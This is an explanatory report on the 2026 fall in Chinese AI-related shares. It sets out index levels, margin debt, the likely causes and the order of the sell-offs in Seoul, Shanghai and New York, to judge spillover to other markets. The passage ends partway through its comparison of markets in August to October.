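# Spillover from China's 2026 AI stock crash to AI markets in the rest of the world

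## What happened to Chinese AI shares in 2026?

As a group, Chinese AI shares rose by about three quarters in the spring of 2026, began falling at the end of June, and had lost at least two fifths of their value by late October. Most are shares in companies that design chips, build robots or make parts for data centres, and most trade in Shanghai and Shenzhen. On 6 November 2026 the news magazine The Week published an explainer on the collapse, Schwartz's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting* (2026). The magazine's summary of the piece ended with the question "Will the change affect the rest of the world's AI markets?"

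Most of the fall therefore came between July and October, while the label "burst" spread in November. Reuters had already used it on 26 October, in an analysis that The Straits Times in Singapore published the next day as *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Chang's *China AI stock bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%* (2026) followed on 30 October in Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade paper for the electronics industry, and The Week used the label a week later. The main index of these shares rose by more than a fifth in November, with nearly all of the gain coming in two days.

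### The markets and the terms

Chinese companies sell their shares mainly in mainland China and Hong Kong. A-shares trade in yuan on the mainland exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Hong Kong has its own exchange, currency and rules. Foreigners can buy A-shares, and mainlanders can buy Hong Kong shares, through a trading link called Stock Connect. Small investors dominate the mainland market, which is one reason prices there swing widely.

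Most of the headlines refer to the STAR50, which covers the 50 largest companies on Shanghai's STAR board that trade actively enough to qualify. (The STAR Composite covers the whole board.) Shanghai opened the board in June 2019 for companies in high technology and "strategic emerging" industries, according to Xinhua's *Chine : l'indice composite STAR bondit de 12%* (2026). Most of the companies in the STAR50 make chips or AI hardware, but it is a technology index rather than an AI index, as Sunny K S points out in *China's AI Stocks Rebound After $480 Billion Rout. Is the Worst Over?* A 40% fall in the STAR50 therefore does not mean that the Chinese AI industry shrank by 40%.

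ChiNext is the nearest equivalent in Shenzhen. Xinhua calls it a "Nasdaq-style board of growth enterprises" in *China's key stock indexes surge across the board* (2026). The ChiNext index also leans towards hardware. The CSI 300 is the broad benchmark, covering 300 large companies from both mainland exchanges, including banks and liquor makers.

AI had become a large part of all of these. According to Goldman Sachs figures that Reuters quoted in late October, AI companies made up 42% of the market value of Chinese shares across the mainland and Hong Kong, and 57% of turnover (the value of shares traded). These figures imply that, relative to market value, turnover in AI shares was about 1.8 times that in other shares. When a group that large falls, the broad indexes fall too, even if every other share price stays the same.

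A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. People call a rise in prices a bubble when they judge that it has gone further than the companies' profits are likely to justify. The usual yardstick is the price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share. Reuters reported that the STAR50's ratio on past profits (the "trailing" ratio) was nearly 250 at its height and around 100 in late October, against 30 for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on New York's technology-heavy exchange. At 100 times earnings, the STAR50 shares still cost more than three times as much per unit of profit as American technology shares, so writers who said the bubble had burst were not saying that the shares had become cheap.

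Spillover is the part of a price fall in one market that is caused by a fall in another. A common shock is an event, such as a rise in interest rates, that moves several markets at once without any of them causing the others to move. Suppose the Shanghai market drops 5% on a Monday and the Seoul market drops 3% on Tuesday. Seoul's drop may be spillover, a reaction to the same news from Washington that moved Shanghai, or some of each. Only the part of the drop that Seoul would have avoided if Shanghai had held steady counts as spillover.

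### The rise

The STAR50 ended 2025 at about 1,344 points and fell by some 6% in the first quarter of 2026, judging from its later gains. It then rose by about 75% between April and June, outperforming even South Korea's main index, the Kospi, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg data. On 30 June it gained 3.85% and closed at 2,207.86, according to *今日股市0630丨科创50指数半年大涨超60%* (2026), a daily market summary from the Shanghai business broadcaster Yicai (第一财经).

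Few other Chinese shares rose like this. Over the half-year the STAR50 gained 64.25% and ChiNext 35.58%, while the Shanghai Composite, which tracks the whole Shanghai exchange, gained 3.16%, according to 管 (2026), in *A股半年收官*. Shares in makers of chip-manufacturing equipment rose 162% over the same period and one supplier of materials to chip plants rose more than 770%, while the liquor maker Gujing Gongjiu lost almost 40%, according to 黄 (2026), in *A股上半年收官！沪指涨3.16%，科创50涨近64%*. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, climbed over 7% to a record on 30 June and passed a market value of 1 trillion yuan, or roughly US$150 billion. The index of Shanghai's 50 biggest companies fell over the half-year.

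### The peak, the fall and the level in December

Journalists disagree about whether the peak came in June (Chang) or July (Sunny K S). The best supported date is 30 June, given by ChinaTechNews. A closing figure was published for that day, and the date fits Reuters's report that the fall to 26 October took "less than four months". The July date may come from measuring the loss over the second half of the year, which starts from the 30 June close, or from a brief intraday high.

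The combined value of all mainland shares peaked in May, and the CSI 300 had its highest close on 22 June, at 5,059.66. The STAR50 peaked after both and then fell the furthest.

By the middle of October it was down nearly 40% since the end of June, the worst performance of any major technology index in the world, and ChiNext was down 36%. The broader CSI 300 entered a bear market on 22 October, when it lost 1.84% and closed at 4,036.30, 20.2% below its June high (EconoTimes, *China’s CSI 300 Enters Bear Market After 20.2% Drop From June Peak*, 2026). The index rose 1.7% the next day, to about 19% below the high (EconoTimes, *China’s Stock Slide Puts Earnings Forecasts Under Pressure*, 2026), but still ended the week lower. In a 26 October review of the whole decline, Reuters found no obvious trigger.

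The STAR50 fell further than the 40% given in the Reuters analysis, a figure nearly every later article repeats. The index dropped 4.8% on 27 October, recovered 2.45% on the 28th, and ended the month lower than when Reuters made its calculation. Its October close can be estimated from later reports. The index fell 3.54% to 1,371.68 on 1 December, according to the financial site JRJ, 金融界's *A股收评：科技股反弹行情降温* (2026), so it had closed at about 1,422 on 30 November. It had risen 22.5% over November, according to the news portal China.com, 中华网's *A股主要指数11月收红 修复动力积聚* (2026). These figures imply a close of about 1,161 on 30 October, some 47% below the June peak.

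The STAR50 changed little over most of November, while other indexes kept falling. On 26 November the Shanghai Composite, the Shenzhen Component and ChiNext all hit their lowest points of the year during the day, according to 中华网's *今日这些个股异动 市场两端同步改善* (2026). The STAR50 fell 1.36% that day and closed near 1,170, almost exactly where it had ended October. ChiNext had by then lost half its June value. Daily trading had also fallen, from 3.3 trillion yuan of shares on 30 June to 1.3 trillion on 26 November.

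The next day the STAR50 jumped by more than 15% and ChiNext by 11.61% (中华网, *A股放量大涨 国常会积极信号提振市场*, 2026), after the Chinese cabinet promised further support for the market. Another gain of 5.63% followed on Monday 30 November. Those two sessions account for almost all of the month's gain, part of which was soon lost.

In the table below, the exact levels are published closes. Levels marked "about" are calculated from those closes and the percentage moves reported around the same dates.

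| Date | STAR50 | Compared with 30 June | ChiNext | Compared with 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 1,344 | −39% | about 3,203 | −26% |
| 30 June 2026 | 2,207.86 | | 4,342.71 | |
| 30 October | about 1,161 | −47% | about 2,414 | −44% |
| 26 November | about 1,170 | −47% | about 2,190 | −50% |
| 30 November | about 1,422 | −36% | about 2,542 | −41% |
| 3 December | 1,383.20 | −37% | 2,464.51 | −43% |
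| 4 December | about 1,361 | −38% | about 2,354 | −46% |

The closes for 3 December come from 金融界's *A股收评：创业板冲高回落，科创50跌超1%* (2026). On 4 December the STAR50 lost 1.6% and ChiNext 4.48%, according to the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) in *A股收评：创业板指午后跌幅扩大收跌4.48%* (2026). The STAR50's trough was thus at least 47% below its peak, and by early December the index had recovered to 38% below it.

Whether the fall counts as a disaster depends largely on the starting date. Someone who bought the STAR50 at New Year was about 1% ahead on 4 December, while someone who bought ChiNext at the same time was about 27% behind. A buyer of either index at the end of June had lost more than a third. Recovering from a loss also takes a larger percentage gain than the loss itself. A share that has fallen 40% must rise by almost 67% to regain its old price, as Sunny K S notes, and one that has fallen 47% must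 rise by about 90%. The CSI 300 was at 4,059.93 on 3 December, 19.8% below its June high and just short of a bear market.

### What the two loss figures cover

Reports of the crash give two different figures for the losses, sometimes in the same article. The STAR50's companies lost US$480 billion in market value in the nearly four months to late October. The other figure, US$2.4 trillion, is a Bloomberg estimate of the losses across all mainland shares, AI or not, since a high in May, as EconoTimes explains in *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026). *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026), which ChinaTechNews republished from the news site Decrypt, gives both figures.

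The losses of US$480 billion and US$2.4 trillion do not conflict, but they are measured from different dates. The STAR50 was still rising toward its peak between the May high and the end of June, so its companies' loss measured from May must have been less than US$480 billion. At least four fifths of the US$2.4 trillion therefore came from other shares. Some of these were also AI companies, mainly on ChiNext. The rest were banks, consumer companies and other mainland-listed businesses, at a time when consumer spending was weak. For judging how the AI crash affected other countries, US$480 billion is the closer figure, though it leaves out AI companies listed in Shenzhen, and US$2.4 trillion is much too broad.

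Both sums are falls in market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The falls made shareholders poorer on paper, each by an amount that depends on what they paid, but took no cash from the companies. The whole STAR50 lost less market value in four months than Nvidia, the American company whose chips power most AI, lost on a single day in January 2025, when its value fell by nearly US$600 billion.

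### Unitree, MetaX and Moore Threads

When the robot maker Unitree sold shares to the public in the summer, small investors applied for 8,000 times as many as were on offer. Trading began in August, and by late October the price had halved. ChinaTechNews, which calls the company Yushu after its Chinese name, also reports a fall of about 50% from the August high. The shares then rose 9% on 28 October, just before the company's quarterly results.

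Oddly, the enormous demand for Unitree came after the wider group of technology shares in the STAR50 had peaked at the end of June. Many small investors seem to have taken the summer's losses for a pause. Part of Unitree's attraction was its state backing. Chen Wensheng, who runs a small business on the southern island of Hainan, told Reuters he bought into the rally because he saw official support for companies like Unitree, which had state-backed funds among its investors. By October, he and his friends were sitting on losses.

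MetaX and Moore Threads design chips for training and running AI models, and investors valued them as possible Chinese replacements for Nvidia. Both listed in 2025, when MetaX rose 700% on its debut and Moore Threads 400%. Between July and late October 2026, both lost about half their value. Investors who received shares at the offer price may well still be in profit, but those who bought in the last week of June are not. The heavy turnover in AI shares suggests that many people bought late.

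All three fell further than the STAR50 over the period Reuters measured. They were also among the shares most directly tied to Chinese AI that ordinary savers could buy. They had short trading histories, and their prices depended almost entirely on expected future sales.

### Hardware on the mainland, platforms in Hong Kong

Tencent and Alibaba are probably the Chinese AI companies best known abroad. Both are internet companies that develop AI models. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat, and Alibaba runs shopping sites and a large cloud business. Their main Chinese listings are in Hong Kong, and their shares performed differently in 2026.

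On the morning of 30 June, hours before the STAR50 peaked, Singapore's Business Times published *China misses out on AI boom* (2026). It reported that Tencent and Alibaba had fallen by more than 29%, losing US$337 billion in value. The MSCI China index, which many foreign funds use to measure Chinese shares and in which the two companies have a large weight, was down 15%. Only Indonesia's market had done worse, and Chinese shares were trailing those of other countries by the widest margin since 2001.

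Both descriptions of the first half were accurate. The STAR50 gained 64% while MSCI China lost 15%, because the STAR50 holds companies that sell chips and equipment for AI and MSCI China gives most weight to companies that have to buy them. The boom that "burst" in the autumn was in mainland hardware. The platforms had taken their losses months earlier, when two companies lost US$337 billion, equal to 70% of what all fifty members of the STAR50 lost between July and late October.

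This complicates The Week's question. A fund manager in London or New York whose Chinese holdings were mainly Tencent and Alibaba had already seen them fall sharply by midsummer, when American and Korean AI shares were rising and nobody was writing about a Chinese crash. The second fall, which made the headlines, hit a market where people like Chen Wensheng do most of the trading.

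## Why did Chinese AI shares fall?

Nobody has found a single event that set off the fall. According to the analysis in The Straits Times, the traders who spoke to Reuters in late October blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. Others pointed to borrowed money, rising American interest rates and doubts about whether spending on AI will pay off. Most of these probably played some part.

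Some causes of a fall in Chinese AI shares, such as heavy borrowing by Chinese savers, directly affect only Chinese shares, while others, such as higher American interest rates, affect AI shares everywhere. The difference matters to other countries because only losses from Chinese causes can spill over into their markets, since American rates already affect those markets directly. If a shock from abroad starts the selling and a problem within China makes it worse, only the losses added by the Chinese problem can spill over. An American ban on Chinese parts counts as a Chinese cause here because it hurts Chinese companies and not their foreign rivals.

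### Profits rose while prices fell

The STAR50 fell 40% because investors paid less for each yuan of profit, even though the profits behind the index rose. Its trailing price-to-earnings ratio dropped from nearly 250 to around 100, or 0.4 times its old level. With the index at 0.6 times its old level, profits must have risen by about half (0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5). If profits had stayed flat, the same drop in the ratio would have cut the index by 60%.

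This assumes that the ratio and the index peaked together, but Reuters does not say when the ratio peaked. If the ratio had already fallen to 200 by 30 June, profits rose by only a fifth, and if it was below about 167, profits fell. The index's membership also changed, and replacing a loss-making company with a profitable one raises the index's profits even if no company earns more. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, but it is fairly safe to say that profits rose. Beijing Business Today also concluded that valuations had fallen, not profits, in an article republished as 东方财富网's *3个月回撤超两成！科创50指数跌至近半年低位* (2026).

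Buyers in June had paid for much more growth than that. At its peak, the STAR50 traded at more than 80 times forward earnings, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value*. Compared with a trailing ratio of nearly 250, this implies that analysts expected profits to roughly triple. Shares priced for that much growth can fall even after good results if buyers begin to doubt that the remaining growth will follow.

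A collapse in Chinese chip sales would have reduced orders for foreign suppliers, but a fall in what investors will pay for growing profits has no such direct effect and would reach other countries mainly through the investors themselves. Lower valuations in China do not prove that the cause was Chinese, though. The brokerage CITIC Securities also described the global fall in technology shares as a result of lower valuations, not lower profit forecasts, according to a fund promotion that 第一财经 published in November.

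### Small investors and borrowed money

Borrowed money is the best documented of the Chinese causes. In margin trading, an investor borrows from a broker to buy shares and leaves shares or cash with the broker as security. If prices fall far enough, the broker demands more security (a margin call). An investor who cannot provide it must sell, or the broker sells for them. Those sales push prices down further, which can trigger margin calls for other investors.

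Outstanding margin loans, plus a small amount of shares lent for short selling, rose from 2.56 trillion yuan at the start of 2026 to 3.03 trillion on 25 June, five days before the STAR50 peaked. The total fell to 2.41 trillion by 27 October (黄, 2026, *两融余额回撤6200亿，杠杆资金结构性换仓*) and 2.22 trillion by 20 November (金融界, 2026, *科技股去杠杆！创业板一周大跌8.8%*).

The borrowing was concentrated in AI hardware. Margin buyers put 270 billion of the 473 billion yuan they added in the first half into electronics companies, then took 212 billion of it out between July and late October. Their favourite share was Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical transceivers, the parts that let chips in a data centre exchange data as light. They put 22.7 billion yuan into it in the first half and took out 22.8 billion over the following four months. By late October the share price had fallen roughly 60% from its summer high.

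Investors were betting very little on prices falling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Their selling can restrain a boom, and their buying provides some demand in a slump. In late October, Chinese investors owed about 83 yuan on shares bought with borrowed money for every yuan of shares they had borrowed to sell. Caixin's *A股急涨急跌 单边杠杆市显现另一面* (2026) warned that in such a lopsided market, risk builds up while prices rise and is released all at once when they start to fall.

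On Friday 17 July, the STAR50 fell more than 7% and the margin balance shrank by 2.8%, its fastest one-day contraction since January 2016, according to 中财网's *杠杆资金加速疯狂出逃 A股融资余额创2016年来最大降幅* (2026). Investors had borrowed most heavily to buy memory-chip shares. When those shares fell, margin calls may have forced their owners to sell other holdings too. According to China Money Network's *Chinese Brokerages Tighten Client Scrutiny Amid Risk Concerns* (2026), brokerage account managers reported that a significant number of small investors lost their positions in late July.

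Still, borrowed money seems to have deepened the fall rather than started it. CITIC Securities compared the 100 shares most popular with professional funds with the 100 that had the most margin debt. The funds' favourites fell further until 9 October, and the margin-heavy group had the larger loss only on 15 October, according to 中财网's *A股近一个月融资净流出超千亿* (2026). In the autumn, at least, the professionals' shares fell first. Margin accounts also held collateral worth 255% of their debts on average on 19 October, down from 280% in late September, so the typical borrower was not close to a forced sale. The entire 620 billion yuan reduction in margin debt over four months was less than half of what the market traded on one quiet day in November. Forced selling can still move prices a long way when few people want to buy, but most of those who repaid their loans seem to have done so by choice.

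Several well-known fund managers who normally looked for cheap shares switched from consumer companies to chip and transceiver makers in the second quarter, probably near the market's peak. One of them, Liu Yanchun of Great Wall Invesco, lost 28% in July, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese fund managers' pursuit of AI plays backfires* (2026). After cautious managers like Liu had bought in, fewer potential buyers remained.

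### Official restraint, new shares and tax bills

The Chinese authorities wanted a slow, steady rise and tried to restrain the boom. State-backed investors sold shares during rallies, while regulators cracked down on borrowing and on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Reuters contrasts these measures with the frenzy and does not blame them for the crash. State selling added to the supply of shares, but without dates or amounts it is impossible to tell whether it helped start the fall.

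The timing of the borrowing rules suggests that they did not cause the fall. Yicai Global's *China's Stock Exchanges Cut Margin Requirements Again to Boost Sluggish Market* reports that the exchanges cut the minimum margin requirement, the amount of their own money investors must put up for each yuan borrowed, from 100% to 80% in late November. They had raised it about ten and a half months earlier, which puts the increase in January. Margin debt then grew by almost half a trillion yuan, so the increase did not stop the rally at the time and was not clearly what ended it later. Brokers such as CITIC Securities and East Money were applying stricter checks to borrowers by August, when the fall was well under way. Those checks may have kept new buyers out and prolonged the decline.

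A large share sale probably had a larger effect in July. CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, was about to list in Shanghai, and investors who want shares in a very large offering often sell other shares to pay for them. *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters* (Zhang, 2026) reports that brokers and fund managers named the CXMT offering as one reason for the STAR50's first 10% drop, along with profit-taking and fear of higher American interest rates. Margin buyers then put 8.5 billion yuan into CXMT between July and late October while pulling money out of almost every other chip company. CXMT did divert money from other shares, but the amount was small compared with the 212 billion yuan that left electronics.

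The traders did not tell Reuters how large the tax bills were or which taxes they meant, so the bills are a weak explanation for a loss of US$480 billion.

### Two warnings in June

Just before the boom ended, two Chinese hedge funds told their clients that it would. Wealspring, a Shanghai firm led by Yang Dong, published its half-year letter on 23 June, a week before the STAR50's peak. The letter forecast that many popular A-shares would very probably lose 80% or 90% of their value, as quoted in 金融界's *基金“业界良心”又吹哨？杨东旗下宁泉资产警示AI泡沫* (2026). Yang had earlier urged clients to take their money out in 2007, when the Shanghai index passed 6,000, and had turned bearish again in 2015.

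Wealspring questioned the companies as well as their share prices. It wrote that most makers of AI hardware have ordinary businesses with little lasting protection from competitors, and have to keep investing to grow. One wave of demand had given them enormous valuations. Solar manufacturers had gone through the same cycle a few years earlier, when shortages, huge profits and long order books gave way to a painful reversal. The mood reminded Wealspring of the "mindless buying" of 2015. The firm also argued that overstretched prices were enough to cause a crash even if demand didn't slow, which would explain why Reuters found no trigger.

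Li Bei, who runs the hedge fund Banxia, thought the trigger had already appeared in America. In a letter dated 21 June, she pointed to slowing revenue growth at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to 金融界's *坚守“老登股”，半夏投资旗下私募产品近一个月下跌超27%* (2026). She expected investors to lower their forecasts for data-centre spending as a result. She wrote that big American technology shares had already fallen by 10%, and that shares in chip and component makers were still rising only because orders at the far end of a supply chain react late.

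Neither manager was neutral. Li's main fund had lost 27% in about a month by holding property, energy and consumer shares while other investors bought AI, and Wealspring began the argument in its letter by apologising for poor results. Li told clients that they were free to withdraw their money but begged them to be careful about chasing AI with it, "even if you scold me" (李, 2026, *旗下产品一周重挫15%，“金融女神”李蓓解释原因*). The STAR50 kept rising for a week after her letter, so the warnings can hardly have started the selling. The managers were right about the timing, but the 80% to 90% fall that Wealspring warned of was far larger than any fall in the main indexes by December, and even Innolight had lost about 60% by late October.

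The letters also differed on where the cause lay. Banxia blamed a trigger in the United States. Wealspring blamed overpriced Chinese shares, but saw the bubble as global because American shares were worth more relative to the economy than at the height of the dot-com boom.

### Doubts about AI spending, interest rates and oil

The global explanation starts with spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, whose data centres use most of the world's AI chips. In July investors began to doubt that this spending would earn an adequate return. Mainland Chinese technology shares had their biggest monthly falls in the same month, during what ChinaTechNews called a "global unravelling" of AI bets. According to *‘Big Short’ 2.0?* (Wu, 2026), Michael Burry, the American investor known for betting against the housing market before 2008, had announced larger bets against Nvidia and other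 American-listed shares on 30 June, the day the STAR50 peaked. The shared date is probably a coincidence, but investors were also worried about AI shares outside China.

Bad news from abroad was enough to push Chinese shares down again in the autumn. On 29 October the STAR50 fell more than 4% during the day, to 1,223.62, after Samsung reported disappointing chip profits and Alphabet, Google's parent company, missed its sales forecasts, according to 金融界's *科创50创去年9月以来新低，较年内高位回撤45%* (2026).

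Rising American interest rates were a second outside pressure on Chinese AI shares. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose by about one percentage point between July and October and reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002, according to 金融界's *国产芯片越来越强，科创50现在的估值怎么看？* (2026). It was still near 5% in late October. Investors compare a company's future profits with what a safe bond would pay, so higher yields make distant profits worth less today. A profit of 100 yuan due in ten years is worth about 66 yuan now at a rate of 4.3%, and about 60 yuan at 5.3%, or 9% less. A profit due in twenty years loses 17% of its present value. Companies like those in the STAR50, whose profits lie mostly in the future, therefore lose more value than banks when yields rise.

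Even 17% is less than half of the STAR50's fall, and that figure is high because it applies the whole American increase to profits earned in yuan. In past months when the American yield rose by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the STAR50 lost 3.2% on average, so four such months in a row would lower it by about 12%. The 3.2% comes from a text promoting a STAR50 fund, whose sellers had reason to blame losses on a temporary, foreign cause, so it is unlikely to understate the effect of rates.

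Expensive oil hurt shares mainly in the same way, by raising inflation and with it the prospect of higher interest rates. Brent crude was above US$111 a barrel in late October, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion*. In mid-June, however, a provisional settlement between the United States and Iran was pushing oil prices down. Expensive oil may have deepened the autumn losses, but it is a poor explanation for why the market began to fall at the end of June.

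To separate foreign from domestic influences, Goldman Sachs strategists compared about 360 Chinese AI companies that earn more than 40% of their revenue abroad with about 880 that earn less than 10% there. By early October the exporters had fallen 23% from their recent high and given up about ten percentage points of their lead over the domestic group, according to 冯 (2026), in *高盛：AI已改写中国股市格局*. The exporters' shares also followed global AI shares more closely. One would expect both results if much of the decline had foreign causes.

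But the STAR50 does not fit that pattern well. MetaX and Moore Threads, which aim to replace Nvidia, halved in value, and by mid-October the whole index had fallen slightly further than ChiNext, where Innolight and other big exporters trade. Goldman's steadier domestic group includes hundreds of companies outside the STAR50. The most expensive domestic chip shares did not depend on American customers, and high starting prices and borrowed money explain their crash better than foreign demand does. Their fall is the part of the crash most likely to have had Chinese causes. Roughly speaking, global doubts and interest rates started the decline and kept renewing it, while Chinese valuations and leverage made it much deeper than elsewhere.

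### A burst bubble or a chance to buy

By late October, investors disagreed about whether the shares had fallen far enough. Dong Baozhen, a fund manager in Beijing, told Reuters that the market had become a "speculative crazy bull" and that the bubble was now bursting. Leo Wang of Qianchuang Capital blamed the emphasis on technology companies' weight in the main indexes, which he thought had inflated some sectors and drained money from others. Wang Zhuo of Shanghai Zhuozhu Investment Management expected chipmakers and AI suppliers to end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers". If Wang Zhuo is right, these companies will never earn the profits that would justify today's share prices. There was no sign of a price war among AI chipmakers yet, and Chinese producers were raising their prices in mid-October.

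William Bratton of BNP Paribas Securities, by contrast, saw opportunities for careful buyers, and Goldman Sachs put Innolight and CXMT on a revised list of recommended shares. Goldman's strategists cited forecasts that the exporters' profits would grow by 42% a year for two years, strong state support for AI in China, and low foreign fund ownership of the sector, which left room for new buyers. A selected group of 20 leading exporters traded at 21 times forecast 2027 profits, according to 赵 in *AI重塑中国股市格局！高盛详解中国AI投资双主线*.

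To some extent the two camps were talking about different shares. The figure sceptics cited most, 100 times past earnings, is for the STAR50. ChiNext traded at about 35 times in early October, according to 中财网's *半导体中国增速超131% 科创50估值达历史79%分位* (2026), and below 30 by the end of the month, no more expensive than the Nasdaq 100. The STAR50 looked cheaper on forecasts, at about 41 times 2027 profits, according to the Securities Times (证券时报). But at an unchanged price, reaching that ratio would require its companies' profits to grow to almost two and a half times their past level.

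Optimistic calls on Chinese AI shares have a poor record in 2026. In early July, days after the peak, Goldman advised clients to buy China's "AI value chain" (财联社, *高盛发声：做多中国AI价值链*, 2026). HSBC Jintrust and UBS were still positive in mid-July, when the STAR50 had lost a little over 10%. Someone who bought the index then had lost about a third by late October. Low prices improve the odds for later buyers, but Goldman's case for the exporters still depends on the hyperscalers continuing to spend, as does the case for Nvidia.

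## Which fell first, AI shares in China or AI shares elsewhere?

In late October, several writers treated Chinese AI shares as the first to fall and wondered whether the rest of the world would follow. The Reuters analysis in The Straits Times called the crash "an ill omen for wobbly world markets". The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was then only 6% below a record it had set three weeks earlier. On 28 October, Tiarsmith (2026) asked in *Investors Who Piled Into China's AI Boom Just Watched About $480 Billion* whether American AI investors were next. The Chinese fall had raised concerns about valuations and profits, but analysts who spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA thought it did not necessarily mean trouble for the global market (*Has China’s AI bubble burst?*, 2026).

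A week later the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months, and by 20 November it was 11% lower than at the end of October. This fall does not prove the CNA analysts wrong, since the Chinese crash may not have caused it.

Korean AI shares fell before Chinese AI shares. The Kospi in Seoul, which owed its boom to the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, peaked on 19 June, eleven days before the STAR50. By mid-July the Kospi had lost more than a quarter of its value and the STAR50 about a tenth. American AI shares dipped in the summer, recovered, and began their larger fall only in October.

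### The sell-offs of 2026 in order

The table lists the main falls outside China, the reasons journalists gave at the time, and what Chinese shares did around the same dates. Shanghai closes at 2 or 3 a.m. New York time, depending on the season, so New York traders know Shanghai's Thursday results before their own Thursday session begins. Shanghai traders can first react to a Thursday fall in New York on Friday.

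| Date | Fall outside China | Reported trigger | Chinese shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Nasdaq 100 closes more than 10% below its record | Not mainly doubts about AI spending | STAR50 down about 6% over the quarter |
| 5–8 June | American chip shares fall on the 5th; Kospi −8.3% on the 8th | Fear that chip profits had peaked; interest rates | STAR50 in the middle of its rally |
| 23–26 June | Kospi down almost 10% on the 23rd and 5.8% on the 26th | Profit-taking in chip shares (26th) | CSI 300 peaks on the 22nd, STAR50 on the 30th |
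| 13 July | Kospi −9.0% | Rout in chip shares | STAR50 down just over 10% in two weeks |
| 29 July | Nasdaq 100 again more than 10% below its record | Accounts differ | Mainland technology shares have their worst month |
| 6 August | Kospi −4.6% | Weak chip shares | CSI 300 begins 12 weeks of losses soon afterwards |
| 15 October | Kospi −7.6% | American inflation and bond yields; AI spending | CSI 300 down 2.4% between the 13th and the 19th |
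| 30 October | Nasdaq 100 −3.5%; Philadelphia chip index −7.2% | Weak sales forecast from Intel | STAR50 down roughly 5% |
| 4 November | Nvidia −3.2%; Kospi −5.3% the next day | Midterm elections; borrowing costs | Strong gains on the 5th |
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite −5.5%; Philadelphia chip index −12% | Fear that Democrats would slow data-centre building | Shanghai Composite −1.1% on the 6th |
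| Week to 20 November | Nasdaq Composite down about 10% | Financing costs, AI spending, possible American laws | ChiNext −8.8% |
| 24 November | Nasdaq Composite −1.8% in morning trading | Profit-taking after a 6.5% jump | ChiNext at its low for the year on the 26th |
| 1 December | S&P 500 in a correction, its gains for the year gone | Selling of AI shares | STAR50 −3.5% |

The fall in March belongs in the list, but both the American and the Chinese index rose steeply in the spring, so nothing in the first quarter explains the Chinese crash. *The Nasdaq 100 Briefly Fell Into a Correction* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 closed at 23,132.77 on 27 March. It adds that investors' worries have shifted since the falls of March and July to whether spending on data centres will pay off. Accounts of July differ, and ChinaTechNews dated the "global unravelling" of AI bets to that month.

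### Seoul before Shanghai

The Kospi fell 8.29% on Monday 8 June. *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (Jun, 2026) described the fall as part of a broad correction in chip shares around the world. Investors feared that chipmakers' profits were about to stop growing and that interest rates would rise. But by 19 June the Kospi had gained about a quarter from its 8 June close and reached 9,385 points, its peak for the year.

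On 23 June the Kospi lost almost 10%, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, had its worst day until November. On 26 June the Kospi fell another 5.81% to 8,411.21, and SK Hynix fell 8.36% (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips*). The Kospi was then about 10% below its peak. But in Shanghai, the STAR50 rose for two more trading days.

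The broader Chinese market peaked before the STAR50, which was full of shares that small investors were buying with borrowed money. The CSI 300 had its highest close on Monday 22 June, the first weekday after the Kospi's peak. Because the CSI 300 and the Kospi turned almost together, their falls probably had a common cause.

Another crash followed in Seoul on 13 July. The Kospi fell 8.95% to 6,806.93, Samsung lost 10.7% and SK Hynix lost 15.37%, according to Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 7,000 in 'Black Monday' sell-off*. SK Hynix fell despite its very successful recent stock market debut in New York. The Kospi was now 27% below its peak. Zhang reported two days later that the STAR50 was down only a little over 10%, and it did not crash until 17 July.

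If one of these markets caused the other to fall in the summer, the dates therefore make it more likely that Seoul's fall caused Shanghai's. A common cause is at least as likely. Investors in both places owned shares in memory-chip makers, and lower expectations for memory prices would have pushed all of those shares down.

Korea's Kospi had gained 116% by the end of June, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Kospi Crash* (2026), against 64% for China's STAR50. Reuters wrote in October that the Chinese rally had gone higher than those in the West or elsewhere in Asia, which may be right if measured by valuations. Both indexes were about 40% below their peaks by the middle of October and down by nearly half in late November. Chinese leverage and high valuations made the Chinese crash much deeper than the American one, but not deeper than the Korean one. Korean shares fell about as far without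 any of the specifically Chinese problems, such as the threat of an American ban on Chinese equipment.

### A Chinese fall and an American record

August and September come closest to a natural test of spillover, because Chinese shares fell while American AI shares rose.

The Nasdaq 100's summer decline ended at 27,192 on 29 July. Over the next ten weeks the index rose 15%, closing at a record 31,224.47 on 6 October. The July low was more than 10% below the previous record, which must have been above 30,200, so the October record was at most about 3% higher than the previous one. The Nasdaq 100 had therefore recovered its losses while the STAR50 was heading for a 40% fall.

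Korean shares did not follow the Chinese ones down either, although they had some bad days. On 6 August SK Hynix fell 10.37% and the Kospi 4.58%, to 6,296.38, according to Jun (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles 4.6% as chip stocks falter*. But the Kospi seems to have been back near 6,800 at the start of October, almost exactly where it stood after the crash of 13 July. (This is an estimate. The Korean market lost more than 1,100 trillion won in the seven sessions to 15 October, which was nearly a fifth of its value, and the Kospi ended that day at 5,554.22.)

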